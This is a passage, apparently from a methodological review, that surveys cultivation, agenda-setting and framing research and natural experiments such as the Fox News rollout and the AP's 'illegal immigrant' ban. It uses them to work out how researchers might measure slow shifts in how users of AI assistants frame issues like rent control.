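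If light and heavy viewers are equally numerous, a correlation of 0.09 means a gap between them of about 0.18 SD, or nine percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. A survey of about 1,000 people would usually detect it, so the main obstacle is confounding rather than sample size. If general wariness correlates at 0.3 with both viewing and fear, and television has no effect, viewing and fear will still correlate at 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, which is as large as the average effect.

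The problem is worse for AI assistants because the drift might be smaller. A gap of 0.02 SD between equally sized groups of users and non-users corresponds to a correlation of 0.01 between AI use and framing. A trait that correlates at only 0.1 with both would produce it. Surveys of millions of people would measure such a gap precisely but wouldn't show what caused it.

Defenders of cultivation research argue that television was so widespread that even light viewers had absorbed a great deal of it, and museum.tv calls it remarkable that researchers found any difference between light and heavy viewers. Small differences might then point to large consequences. This argument deserves a proper test because people could make the same case about AI assistants.

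Comparing heavy and light viewers can miss television's effect on the whole population. Suppose each daily hour of television raises fear by 0.05 SD, and light viewers watch for one hour while heavy viewers watch for four. The gap between the groups is 0.15 SD. If the groups are equal in size, people watch for 2.5 hours on average, so television has raised average fear by 0.125 SD compared with no television. If everyone watched for exactly 2.5 hours, the gap would disappear but the average effect would be the same. Light viewers also pick up some of this fear by talking to heavy viewers, which narrows the gap.

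Small average shifts can matter too. Suppose people demand harsher policing only when their fear is at least two SDs above the original average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2.3% of people are that fearful. If everyone's fear rises by 0.1 SD, the share grows to about 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter.

The observed gap between light and heavy viewers is a weak basis for estimating television's total effect. Extrapolating from light viewers to people who watch no television assumes that the first hour of viewing has the same effect as the fourth. If most of the influence comes from the first hour, the gap understates the total, and if only very heavy viewing has any influence, the gap overstates it. If the gap is entirely due to differences in the kind of people who watch a lot, there may be no effect to extrapolate. Defenders of cultivation theory have good reason to say that a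 small correlation cannot refute it, but much less reason to treat that correlation as evidence of a large effect.

Jamieson and Romer compared years rather than heavy and light viewers. They counted violent sequences in 475 hours of popular American dramas broadcast between 1972 and 2010, and compared the yearly counts with the share of Gallup respondents who were afraid to walk alone at night near home. The make-up of the population changes little from year to year, so it should not distort the comparison. Fear was higher in years when television was more violent than its long-run trend would suggest, even after adjusting for the crime rate. However, people did not think that crime was rising more in those years, so television seems to have affected how they felt without giving them the picture of a more dangerous world that Gerbner had predicted.

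Jamieson and Romer's study had only 25 usable years, so it would probably miss any correlation much below 0.5. They also removed the long-run trend from each series first, a standard precaution because any two series that rise steadily will correlate. But if assistants slowly changed how a population frames housing, this step would remove that change along with the trend.

### A randomised test on a whole country

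The strongest test of agenda-setting so far randomised when news stories appeared, and it did not need light users either. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) spent almost five years persuading American news outlets to allow this. Forty-eight outlets, mostly small, took part, 33 of them in the main experiments.

For each experiment, the researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs, and recruited two to five outlets willing to cover it. The outlets agreed on a specific subject and prepared articles in their usual way. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly selected one for the articles to run. In the other week, the outlets behaved as usual. The researchers ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, which gave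 them 70 weeks to compare, and counted Twitter posts across the whole policy area.

About three extra articles led Americans to write some 13,000 extra posts over the week. That equals 62.7% of a normal day's posts in the policy area, or 10.4% of the week's. Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect had faded to about zero by the sixth. The number of different people posting also rose, so the increase did not come from just a few enthusiasts. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. Opinion in the posts shifted 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' position, but this may be because people who already held that position spoke up.

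The experiment by King and colleagues combined more advantages than any earlier study of agenda-setting. Real outlets published real articles for readers who did not know about the experiment, and the timing was random, so other events could explain the result only by coincidence. King and colleagues also accounted for spillover by comparing the entire country with itself in another week, so a post by someone who had only heard about an article from a friend counted as part of the effect.

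The study measured public talk on Twitter, and most people never post about policy. Its design is also best suited to large, short-lived effects. With 35 pairs of weeks, a study will usually detect an effect only if it is at least about half as large as the typical chance difference between paired weeks. Detecting an effect one-tenth as large as that difference would take 784 pairs, or about 30 years. The comparison would also have missed a lasting change in how readers saw an issue whenever the articles ran in the first week of a pair, because the change would still have been present in the second.

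### Whether assistants can set an agenda

Assistants are less likely than newspapers to set the agenda in Cohen's sense, at least while they mostly answer questions. An editor decides that rents will lead the evening news, whereas an assistant usually discusses rents only after a user asks about them, so the user has already chosen the issue. Zu's finding that few conversations are political also suggests this.

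Within the issue, however, the assistant makes many of the choices. A tenant who asks for help with a rent increase may get a letter about notice periods and comparable rents, but no suggestion to contact a tenants' union. A council employee who asks for the main arguments about a rent cap may get five headings, with housing supply first. Assistants can also end an answer by offering to say more about one aspect, which makes that aspect the easiest to ask about next. If assistants set an agenda, it probably consists of subtopics, considerations and options. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether such choices change what a population considers important.

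Repeating the Chapel Hill study with AI assistants would be easy but not very informative. Researchers could rank the considerations in assistants' answers about rent control, rank those that residents name, and correlate the two lists. But developers train assistants on text people wrote, so the lists should resemble each other even if no resident has ever used an assistant.

A version of the New Haven experiment would be far better. Suppose a company's assistant normally mentions allowances for poorer tenants when someone asks about rents, and researchers remove that option from the answers given to a random half of users for a month. A few weeks later, they ask everyone what a city could do about high rents. If 30% of the users who got unaltered answers name allowances and 27% of the others do, the assistant has changed which options come to mind. The study would need about 3,600 people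 in each group to detect that difference, and the company would have to agree to it. It would not measure the effect of anything users passed on to their neighbours.

A cultivation study of assistants would need only a survey, but it would be open to the same doubts as earlier cultivation research about who chooses to be a heavy user. Researchers would also need to show that assistants give people a common message. Gerbner could assume that heavy viewers saw much the same television, but one heavy user of an assistant may ask mostly about computer code and another about recipes. The answers they get might share only a form, such as a habit of setting out considerations on each side. Hermann and colleagues also found weaker associations when studies measured active use of social media. Using an assistant is active almost by definition, though nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for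 assistants.

To copy King and colleagues, a company would randomise by week across the whole country. Its assistant would mention allowances in one week's answers and leave them out the next, while researchers counted how often people raised allowances in public. This design would capture spillover and could show whether an assistant can move public discussion within days. To detect a shift that builds up over years, researchers would have to keep some places or people on a different version of the assistant for much longer than a week.

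## Framing experiments since 1981 and how a frame is measured

To isolate the effect of a frame, researchers show different groups of people different versions of one question or story. Psychologists usually describe a single choice in two logically equivalent ways, while political scientists usually write two texts that stress different considerations.

### Equivalent wordings of one choice

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group of 155 could accept 400 certain deaths or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Both groups had the same options, but 72% chose the certain one when it was described in lives saved, and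 only 22% when it was described in deaths. This gap of 50 percentage points is well above the gap of about 16 points that can be reliably detected with groups of this size.

Tversky and Kahneman explain framing effects by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks to avoid losses, so moving the reference point can reverse their choice.

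Choices also depend on whether options are presented separately or combined. In another problem, 150 people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair is better, with the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, but only 3% chose it. When another 86 people saw the pairs already combined, all of them chose the better one. Residents who think of a rent cap and new construction as rival policies may likewise never consider doing both.

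Equivalent wordings contain the same information, so new facts cannot explain these reversals. But few public disputes can be restated in equivalent wordings, and the experiments last only minutes. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that a person's frame depends partly on the wording of the problem and partly on the person's norms, habits and characteristics. Framing drift would be a change in those habits rather than in the wording, which is what their experiments changed.

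### Emphasis on different considerations

In the best-known emphasis experiment, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed participants one of two local television news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, gave the same result.

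Nelson and colleagues also examined how the stories affected people. Ideas about free speech and public order came to mind equally readily in both groups, but the groups differed in how important they thought public order was. The stories, like priming, changed the weight people gave to a consideration, so a survey of frames should measure how important people think each frame is as well as which ones come to mind.

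Emphasis experiments resemble ordinary media use more closely than the disease problem does, but they are harder to interpret because texts that stress different considerations usually contain different facts too, as in the German studies of rent control.

### When frames compete

Early experiments mostly showed people a single frame, which seldom happens in a public dispute. In 2004 the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault presented two opposing frames together, and participants relied on their own values. Dennis Chong and James Druckman varied the strength of the frames in experiments published in 2007. People who saw competing frames side by side tended to compare them, which made them more likely to reject the weaker one.

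Competing frames affect opinion differently when they arrive at different times. In later experiments, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman tested people again after three weeks and found that they often did not weigh a new frame against an earlier one. Their opinions then tended to follow the latest message. First opinions were more likely to last among people who form a judgement as they read and later remember that judgement rather than the arguments.

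In *What a difference a day makes?*, Lecheler and de Vreese (2011) gave 1,324 people an article about Bulgaria and Romania, which had recently joined the European Union. The article described either the opportunities or the risks that the two countries presented for the EU market. After 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks, some participants read a second article with the same frame, some read one with the opposite frame, and some read nothing more. Opinions moved significantly towards the second frame in six of the eight comparisons in which the frames conflicted.

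Repeating the same frame had no consistent additional effect, but this is weak evidence that repetition does nothing. The comparisons of conflicting frames involved only about 20 to 40 people each. If the groups that saw one frame twice were about as large, and people's answers correlated at 0.7 over time, the study would usually miss any further shift below about 0.4 standard deviations.

### How long a frame lasts

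Experiments with a single exposure have produced different estimates of how long the effect lasts. In the studies that Lecheler and de Vreese review, one effect had disappeared after ten days and another after two weeks, while a third was weaker but still detectable after three weeks. In *Getting real* (2011), the same researchers tracked 625 people for up to two weeks and found "surprisingly persistent" effects.

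Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of repetitive news framing on political opinions over time*, came closest to studying a source that keeps repeating one frame. They gave 296 Dutch adults news articles that stressed either the advantages or the disadvantages of a proposal to spend more on care for the elderly. Some participants read one article. Others read four different articles with the same frame, at the start and after a day, a week and two weeks. The table gives the gap in support between people who read favourable articles and those who read unfavourable ones, on a seven-point scale with an SD of about 1.1.

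| Time of the interview | Gap after one article | Gap after four articles |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the first article | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| After two weeks | 0.13 | 1.12 |
| After six weeks | −0.05 | 0.48 |

The gap of 1.12 may overstate how much the effect accumulated, because it was measured just after participants finished their fourth article. Four weeks later, the gap was back to about its original size. The three extra articles seem to have sustained the initial effect without adding anything that lasted. That conclusion is uncertain, because at six weeks the gaps in the two columns differ by 0.53 points with a standard error of about 0.27, which is at the edge of statistical significance. The people who read four articles had also seen the frame more recently.

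Lecheler and colleagues concluded that the effect persisted only among people with moderate political knowledge, which would fit a similar finding in *Getting real*. But the estimated gap at six weeks was nearly the same for people with low (0.45 points), moderate (0.47) and high (0.48) knowledge. Only the estimate for the moderate group was statistically significant, because it was the most precise. These figures are therefore not evidence that knowledge made a difference.

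### What repetition over years might do

None of these experiments lasted longer than six weeks, so their relevance to years of exposure depends on why framing effects fade. *Fleeting, fading, or far-reaching?* (2012), a theoretical article by Christian Baden and Sophie Lecheler, argues that a frame has a lasting effect only if it durably changes what a person knows, and that the effect disappears if the frame only makes a thought come to mind more easily for a while.

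Suppose each use of an assistant shifts a person's framing by 0.02 SD, and half of any remaining shift fades each week. With daily use, the total shift would level off at about 0.21 SD within a couple of months. It would stay there no matter how many years the person kept using the assistant. Four weeks after they stopped, only 0.013 SD would remain.

If 1% of each day's shift is permanent, the permanent part would be about 0.003 SD after two weeks, which no framing experiment could detect, and about 0.22 SD after three years. The experiments on decay therefore cannot rule out large effects from years of repetition. But they suggest that researchers should interview some people several weeks after their last use of an assistant, because an interview soon after use measures temporary and permanent shifts together.

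This arithmetic assumes that the thousandth exposure has as much effect as the first. People may stop noticing a familiar frame or start to resist it. Some studies of persuasion found resistance after three repetitions, though Lecheler and colleagues saw no sign of it after four articles. Competing sources would also weaken the effect. But many people consult an assistant just before they write a letter or make a decision, so its frame may often be the last one they have seen.

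### Questions about disputes, options and neutrality

Lecheler and colleagues measured support for a policy, as most framing experiments do. A study of framing drift needs questions about the frame itself. For rent control, they might look like this:

| Subject | Question | Coding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute | "The city may cap rents, and residents disagree about it. What is this disagreement about?" | Record every consideration that the answer presents as being at stake. Treat the one with the most space as the main frame, or the earliest one if there is a tie. Record causes and remedies separately. |
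| Options | "What could the city do about high rents? List everything you can think of." | Count each policy once and assign it to a fixed list. Caps of 3% and 5% are one policy. "Do nothing" counts as an option. |
| Neutrality | "Does this summary favour one side?" (−3 = strongly favours tenants, 0 = favours neither, 3 = strongly favours landlords) "What, if anything, does it leave out?" | Use the same summaries in every wave and compare the ratings of each summary separately. Record every consideration that respondents say is missing. |

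The open question about the dispute must come before any question that mentions fairness or supply, or respondents will borrow those words. Under the coding rule, "There aren't enough homes because investors leave flats empty" is coded with supply as the main frame, investors as the cause and no remedy. Recording the cause makes up for the weakness of simple attribute counts. In *Frames in thought and Schema development*, Johansson (2025) analysed open answers from two Swedish experiments, on schools and on antimicrobial resistance, and distinguished changes in which considerations people use from changes in what those considerations mean to them.

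For options, researchers can track the average number that people list and the share of people who name each one. They can also measure how concentrated the answers are. If *p* is each option's share of all mentions, then:

effective number of options = 1 ÷ (sum of all *p*²)

Four options with equal shares of mentions have an effective number of 4. If one option rises to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, the effective number drops to 1.9, although people still name all four.

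Some people who take surveys online may ask an AI assistant to write their answers to open questions, and the results would look like framing drift. Researchers could interview part of the sample in person and check whether the in-person answers change in the same way as the online ones.

To track how people judge neutrality, the set of summaries should include one that discusses fairness and supply but omits property rights. If fewer people notice the omission each year, their idea of a complete summary has probably changed. Including texts that AI systems have processed would also help. In *Lost Before Translation*, people read either an original text or a version that AI had rewritten 100 times in succession. They found the rewritten texts more credible and polished but less balanced. If later readers rated the same rewritten texts as more balanced, that would suggest their standard had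 changed.

### The hostile media effect

Ratings of neutrality also depend on which side the reader is on. In a 1985 study by Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television news coverage of a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side. Researchers call this the hostile media effect.

Because of this effect, an average rating can be misleading. Suppose supporters of a rent cap rate a summary at 1, slightly favourable to landlords, and opponents rate it at −1. If the groups are equally large, the average is 0, although nobody considers the summary neutral. If supporters later make up 60% of the population, the average rises to 0.2, even though neither group has changed its rating. Researchers should therefore compare ratings within each group. In a panel, they can group people by the position they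 held in the first interview.

A smaller gap between the groups could mean that supporters and opponents have come to share a standard of neutrality, or that they care less about rents than before. The question about what the summary leaves out can help distinguish these explanations.

### Scale drift

Scale drift is a change in what survey answers or categories mean to the people who use them. It is a particular problem for surveys of perceived bias, because a rating depends on two things:

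perceived bias = position of the text − the reader's idea of the middle

Suppose a resident rates an assistant's answer about rents at 1 in 2025. Over the next three years, the resident comes to accept the assistant's idea of balance, which shifts what the resident considers neutral by one point. In 2028, the resident rates a similar answer at 0, so a survey of perceived bias would suggest that the assistant had become fairer. If the assistant's answers had also moved one point towards landlords, the rating would still be 1 and the survey would show no change.

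To tell whether the readers' standard or the assistant has changed, researchers can save answers from 2025 and ask people to rate them again in 2028 alongside new ones. If an old answer's rating falls from 1 to 0, the readers' standard has changed. If the old answer still gets a 1 but the new one gets a 0, the assistant has changed.

### Anchoring vignettes

The saved answers work like anchoring vignettes, a method the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues described in 2004. A vignette is a short description of a fictional person or situation, which every respondent rates on the same scale they use to rate their own situation. In one application, Chinese respondents reported having more say over their government than Mexican respondents did. The order reversed when the researchers compared each respondent's answer with their ratings of the vignettes.

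The method assumes that respondents apply the same standard to the vignettes as to everything else, and that they all understand the vignettes in the same way. Someone who recognises a saved text as an assistant's answer might judge it more leniently, which would violate the first assumption. The second can fail when words change meaning. If "affordable housing" comes to mean subsidised flats rather than cheap ones, respondents will be rating something different even though the wording is the same. Vignettes should therefore use concrete descriptions, such as a rent of 40% of a tenant's income.

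### Testing whether questions keep their meaning

When several questions measure one frame, researchers can check whether the questions still relate to the frame in the same way. A common model treats each answer as:

answer = starting level + weight × underlying frame + error

Analysts estimate each question's starting level and weight in every wave and test whether they stay the same. Suppose residents answer three questions about whether rent caps reduce the number of homes, whether the city should build more, and whether planning rules drive up rents. If agreement with all three rises in proportion to their weights, residents probably see rents more as a supply problem. If only the answers about planning rules change, that question may have taken on a new meaning, perhaps because of a local scandal.

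This test cannot detect a change in meaning that shifts the answers to all the questions in the same way a real change in the frame would. For example, if residents became more willing to tick "agree", the model could wrongly count that as drift. A failed test is also ambiguous because, as Johansson argues, models that require meanings to stay fixed can hide the gradual changes researchers are looking for. A question that stops fitting the model is therefore worth investigating before anyone discards it.

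### Fixed codebooks and blind coding

Open answers avoid rating scales, but the way people code them can drift. After reading thousands of answers about housing shortages, a coder may become too quick to label an answer as being about supply. If one team codes the 2025 answers in 2025 and another codes the 2028 answers in 2028, a difference between the teams can look like a change in the population.

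To prevent this, researchers should keep the original answers, remove dates and references to recent events, mix the old and new answers, and have the same people code them all without knowing the year. Any bias then affects both years, even if the coders' own ideas about housing have drifted, provided that they cannot guess the year from the style. The codebook must stay the same for every answer. If a new way of talking about rents appears, the share of answers in the "other" category will rise, and the researchers can add a category and recode the whole archive.

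Existing codebooks are a useful start. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) used 5,933 news articles about immigration, each of which student coders had assigned one of 15 general frames. The codebook defines the economic frame as "Costs, benefits, or other financial implications" and the fairness frame as the "Balance or distribution of rights, responsibilities, and resources". Such categories are too broad for rent control, because a story about a tenant who cannot pay the rent and one about a landlord who cannot afford repairs would both fall under the economic frame.

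The students began by coding alone, then discussed difficult cases in pairs, and finally settled disagreements by discussion. The creators of the collection stressed that a rejected code was not necessarily wrong. A study of drift should keep the codes that people chose before any discussion, because these show how reliable the categories are. Simple agreement is not enough, since coders sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

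kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each assigned the supply frame to 30% of answers, they would agree on 58% by chance. An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.64.

### Coding by language models

Language models can code far more answers than people can. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues used Llama3-8B, a small open model that runs on a single graphics card, to choose among 14 frames and justify each choice step by step. The model agreed with the human codes more often when it had to justify its choices this way than when it received only instructions or a few examples.

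The model's justifications are not evidence that its codes are right. Ten people who coded ten texts and then read the model's reasoning rated its logic 4.1 out of 5 on average. They often found the reasoning sensible even where they had chosen a different frame, and it sometimes led them to reconsider. To validate a model, researchers should therefore have people code a random sample of answers before showing them any of its output.

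That sample gives two accuracy rates. Sensitivity is the share of answers with the supply frame that the model identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves out. The true share of supply answers is then:

true share = (model's share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A new version of a model can create a false trend if its sensitivity or specificity differs from the old version's. Suppose 30% of residents use the supply frame in both 2025 and 2028. A model with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 29% of the 2025 answers as using it. Its replacement, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, labels 35.5% of the 2028 answers that way. The apparent rise of 6.5 points comes entirely from the change of model.

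Using one model to code all the answers removes this problem. Companies retire or alter the models they host, so a small open model that researchers can store and run themselves may be safer than a more capable hosted one. If researchers switch models, they should recode every earlier answer with the new one.

An unchanged model can still produce a false trend if the style of the answers changes. If residents begin to write more like assistants, in tidy sentences that name each consideration, the model may detect the supply frame more often even if it is no more common among residents. To check for this, researchers need people to code answers from every wave.

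The number of human-coded answers then limits how small a change researchers can detect. With 500 human-coded answers per wave, a true share of 30%, and the accuracy of the 2025 model in this example, uncertainty about the model's sensitivity and specificity alone would hide most changes smaller than about six percentage points. Having the model code a million more answers would not reduce that uncertainty. To detect a change of one percentage point, researchers would need about 17,000 human-coded answers in each wave, unless they could assume that the model's accuracy had stayed the same.

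## Staggered rollouts of television, textbooks and news wording, 2007 to 2023

Even with a good measure of frames, researchers studying slow drift need a comparison group that lasts for years. They can rarely withhold a medium from half a population for that long, but new media seldom reach every place at once. Since the 2000s, economists have used these delays to compare towns or provinces that already have a television channel or textbook with those that don't have it yet.

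### Difference-in-differences

Suppose an assistant becomes available in one city in 2024 but not in another. Researchers ask residents of both cities what rent control is about, and count those who treat it mainly as a question of supply:

| | 2023 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with the assistant | 30% | 38% | +8 points |
| City without the assistant | 40% | 46% | +6 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in one city minus the change in the other, or 8 − 6 = 2 points. As in a panel, the subtraction removes stable differences, such as the ten-point gap in 2023, and anything that affects both cities equally.

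Unlike panel analysts, researchers who compare places can interview different people each time, which avoids dropout. They also don't need anyone to report their own use of the assistant, and their estimate includes residents who picked up the frame from their neighbours.

The calculation assumes that without the assistant, the first city would also have risen by six points, to 36%. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. In *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) call it "fundamentally untestable", since nobody can observe the first city without its assistant. Researchers can check whether the two cities moved in parallel before 2024. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but the cities could still have diverged later for reasons other than the assistant.

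The assumption also depends on whether change is measured in points or as a percentage of the starting level. The share in the second city rose by six points, which is 15% of its starting level. If the share in the first city would also have risen by 15% without the assistant, rather than by six points, it would have reached 34.5%, and the effect of the assistant would be 3.5 points instead of 2. Choosing places that start at similar levels reduces this problem.

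### Fox News in American towns

In October 1996, Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a cable channel whose political coverage was to the right of the other main television networks. Most viewers could get it only if their local cable company carried it. Cable systems had room for a limited number of channels, and companies signed agreements with Fox at different times, so one town might get the channel years before its neighbour. By November 2000, it was available in 20% of towns.

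For *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan collected presidential election results from 9,256 towns in 28 states. They compared the Republican share of the two-party vote in 1996, when the channel had barely started, with the share in 2000:

| | 1996 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,807 towns with Fox News by 2000 | 47.9% | 53.8% | +5.9 points |
| 7,449 towns without Fox News | 46.7% | 53.8% | +7.1 points |

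On these figures, Fox News cost the Republicans 1.2 points. But the two groups of towns differed in ways that could affect how their votes changed. Towns with Fox News were larger and more urban, and their cable systems carried an average of 44.5 channels, against 24.7 elsewhere. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore weighted towns by the number of votes cast and compared increasingly similar places:

| Comparison | Estimated effect on the Republican share | Standard error |
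|---|---|---|
| All towns | −0.25 points | 0.37 |
| Adjusted for population characteristics | 0.27 points | 0.24 |
| Also adjusted for the size of the cable system | 0.80 points | 0.26 |
| Also restricted to towns in the same congressional district | 0.42 points | 0.15 |
| Restricted to towns in the same county instead | 0.69 points | 0.14 |

The estimate changes sign along the way, so the result depends on whether similar neighbouring towns would have moved in parallel. DellaVigna and Kaplan checked for false effects from before the channel existed. Relative to other towns, those that later got Fox News moved 0.26 points towards the Republicans between 1988 and 1992, and 0.24 points away from them between 1992 and 1996. Neither figure differs clearly from zero, but the standard errors are about 0.3 points, so these tests would usually miss an earlier trend of 0.42 points.

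A more convincing check uses towns that added Fox News between 2000 and 2003. If the channel had expanded into places that were already turning Republican, these towns should have shifted toward Republicans between 1996 and 2000, before they could watch it. Their estimated shift was −0.01 points, with a standard error of 0.12.

In an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect. That draft gave every town equal weight, included 546 towns with doubtful voting data or only partial access to Fox News, and was missing data from four states. Their reasons for the changes are sensible, since errors in the data tend to hide an effect and a town of 200 voters is weak evidence about the average voter. Still, reasonable choices about the data can make an effect this small appear or disappear.

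A shift of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in an evenly divided vote is about 0.01 SD. That is roughly the smallest shift a panel could detect with 23,500 people in each group and very stable answers. A shift of this size can still matter in a close election. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News moved about 10,800 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes.

The effect is an average over everyone in a town, including the many people who never watched the channel. To estimate the effect on viewers, DellaVigna and Kaplan needed to know how many there were, but their two measures of exposure disagreed, as such measures often do. About 17% of people in a survey recalled watching Fox News in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded at least one full half-hour in a viewing diary. The channel persuaded an estimated 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if the larger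 audience figure is used, and 11% to 28% if the smaller one is used.

Votes are weak evidence of how people framed the election. The Republican share also rose by 0.7 points in Senate elections, most of which Fox News did not cover directly. DellaVigna and Kaplan took this as a sign of a general ideological shift. Viewers may have come to judge politicians by different considerations. But turnout also rose, and some of the gain probably came from conservatives whose views had not changed but who would otherwise not have voted.

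The precision of such a study depends mainly on how many places it covers. Changes in the Republican share had a standard deviation of about four points across towns. If changes in cities' answers about rent control varied as much, a comparison of ten cities with ten others would usually miss any effect below about five points, no matter how many residents the researchers interviewed. Detecting an effect of half a point would take about 1,000 cities in each group. Adjusting for differences between places can reduce these numbers, as it did in the Fox News study.

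### Entertainment television in Italy

Elections four years after a channel's launch may come too soon to show a slow change. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) examines votes cast more than a decade after a network's launch. Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in stages in the early 1980s and broadcast only entertainment. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, people who had received Mediaset early were more likely to vote for his party, and the difference lasted for five elections.

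Heavy viewers, mostly the very young and the elderly, accounted for the effect. Durante and colleagues also found that people exposed to this television as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults. They concluded that these viewers had become more receptive to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric.

If that explanation is right, a medium can change politics through non-political content, and the change may take ten years to show. A one-year panel would have missed it, as would a survey limited to where people got their news. The finding is relevant to assistants because most conversations with them are not about politics either.

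The long delay also weakens the comparison. Berlusconi's party had no votes before 1994, so researchers cannot subtract an earlier vote share the way DellaVigna and Kaplan did. They have to show that places with early access would otherwise have voted like places with later access, but the places could have diverged for many reasons over more than ten years. The long-run difference in votes also does not establish what viewers learned from the programmes. Some may have become less interested in public affairs, while others may have grown fond of the network and its owner.

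### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced a new school curriculum that the government explicitly intended to shape young people's ideology. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the staggered introduction to measure whether it worked. Two students from the same province who started a year apart might have studied different textbooks, while students of the same ages in another province had both studied the old ones. The gap in views within the first pair, minus the gap within the second, estimates the effect of the new textbooks.

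Cantoni and colleagues surveyed 2,000 students at Peking University. Before looking at the answers, they read government documents to see which views the reform was meant to produce, and identified the textbook changes that reflected those aims. Their predictions therefore did not depend on the survey results. A study of assistants could likewise record which considerations an assistant emphasizes, and then test whether those considerations become more common among its users.

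Students who had studied the new curriculum thought better of China's system of government, had different views on democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. Evidence that they behaved differently was mixed. This leaves some doubt about whether their attitudes had changed, because students learn from textbooks what answers their teachers want and may repeat those answers in a survey without believing them.

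The result on democracy is the closest to framing. Students may judge their political system differently because they now mean something different by "democracy". A researcher could count this as a change of frame or as scale drift, and would need open questions or vignettes to describe it properly.

If 1,000 students in the study had used each set of textbooks, a simple comparison would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.13 SD. Adjusting for province and year of entry would typically raise that threshold, because it leaves less variation to compare. Students at one of China's most selective universities may also respond to textbooks differently from other young people. Schoolchildren have to study and pass exams on what a textbook teaches, whereas users can ignore an AI assistant's framing.

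### The Associated Press drops "illegal immigrant"

The closest precedent for framing drift is a style guide change at the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories many American newspapers and broadcasters reprint with few changes. In April 2013, the AP banned the term "illegal immigrant", which it had previously recommended, from its own stories. Djourelova (2023) studied what happened to the wording of other outlets and the views of their readers in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*.

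The term almost vanished from AP stories, mainly because they stopped referring directly to people's legal status. *The power of word choice* (American Economic Association, 2023) reports that the volume of AP's immigration coverage, its sentiment and its political slant in other respects did not change. The ban therefore isolated a change of wording better than most real events could. But it changed more than the label, because a story that no longer mentions legal status also gives readers one less consideration.

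AP changed its wording for every outlet on the same day, so there was no staggered rollout. Djourelova instead compared outlets that had relied heavily on AP for stories about immigrants before the ban with outlets that had relied on it less. The parallel trends assumption is that both groups would have changed their wording at the same rate if AP had kept the term.

Credits to the AP were a poor measure of how much articles relied on its stories. Even among articles whose opening paragraph was almost identical to an AP story, at most 60% credited the agency. Djourelova therefore wrote software that compared each article's opening with AP stories from the day before and counted the article as copied if more than half of the text matched.

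Djourelova reported in a 2020 draft that outlets that relied on AP cut the number of articles containing the term by 28% relative to other outlets. Copied stories accounted for about three-quarters of this relative decline, and for almost all of it at daily newspapers. Journalists at newspapers that relied heavily on AP did not drop the term from their own articles any faster than journalists elsewhere, so there is little sign that they adopted the new wording themselves. A study of assistants would likewise need to distinguish text that people paste from text they write.

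To measure readers' views, Djourelova used 192,072 responses to a national election survey from 2,143 counties. For each SD of additional reliance on AP among a county's newspapers, support for increasing border security fell by about 0.8 points after the ban. The yearly estimates, relative to 2012, show when the change appeared:

| Survey year | Change in support per SD of reliance on AP | Approximate standard error |
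|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −0.3 points | 0.3 |
| 2011 | −0.3 points | 0.5 |
| 2013 | −0.3 points | 0.5 |
| 2014 | −1.2 points | 0.3 |
| 2016 | −0.8 points | 0.3 |
| 2017 | −1.4 points | 0.5 |

Support had been moving roughly in parallel before the ban. It was still lower four years later. The effects in most framing experiments would have faded long before then, but these readers were seeing the new wording throughout. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect grew after 2014.

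The shift on an index of all the immigration questions was about 0.01 SD, close to the smallest effect this study could reliably detect. Self-described moderates and people in places with fewer immigrants shifted more. Djourelova found no effect on nine other issues, including abortion and gay marriage, or on how people voted. Reliance on Reuters, which kept the term until 2014, did not predict a similar shift. These checks make it less likely that counties with AP-dependent newspapers were simply becoming more liberal.

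The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. Djourelova's estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on AP reduced the share of local articles about immigrants that used the term by only about 1.7 percentage points. Support for border security therefore fell by almost half a point for every one-point fall in use of the term. At that rate, support would fall by 45 points among readers who went from seeing the term in every article to never seeing it.

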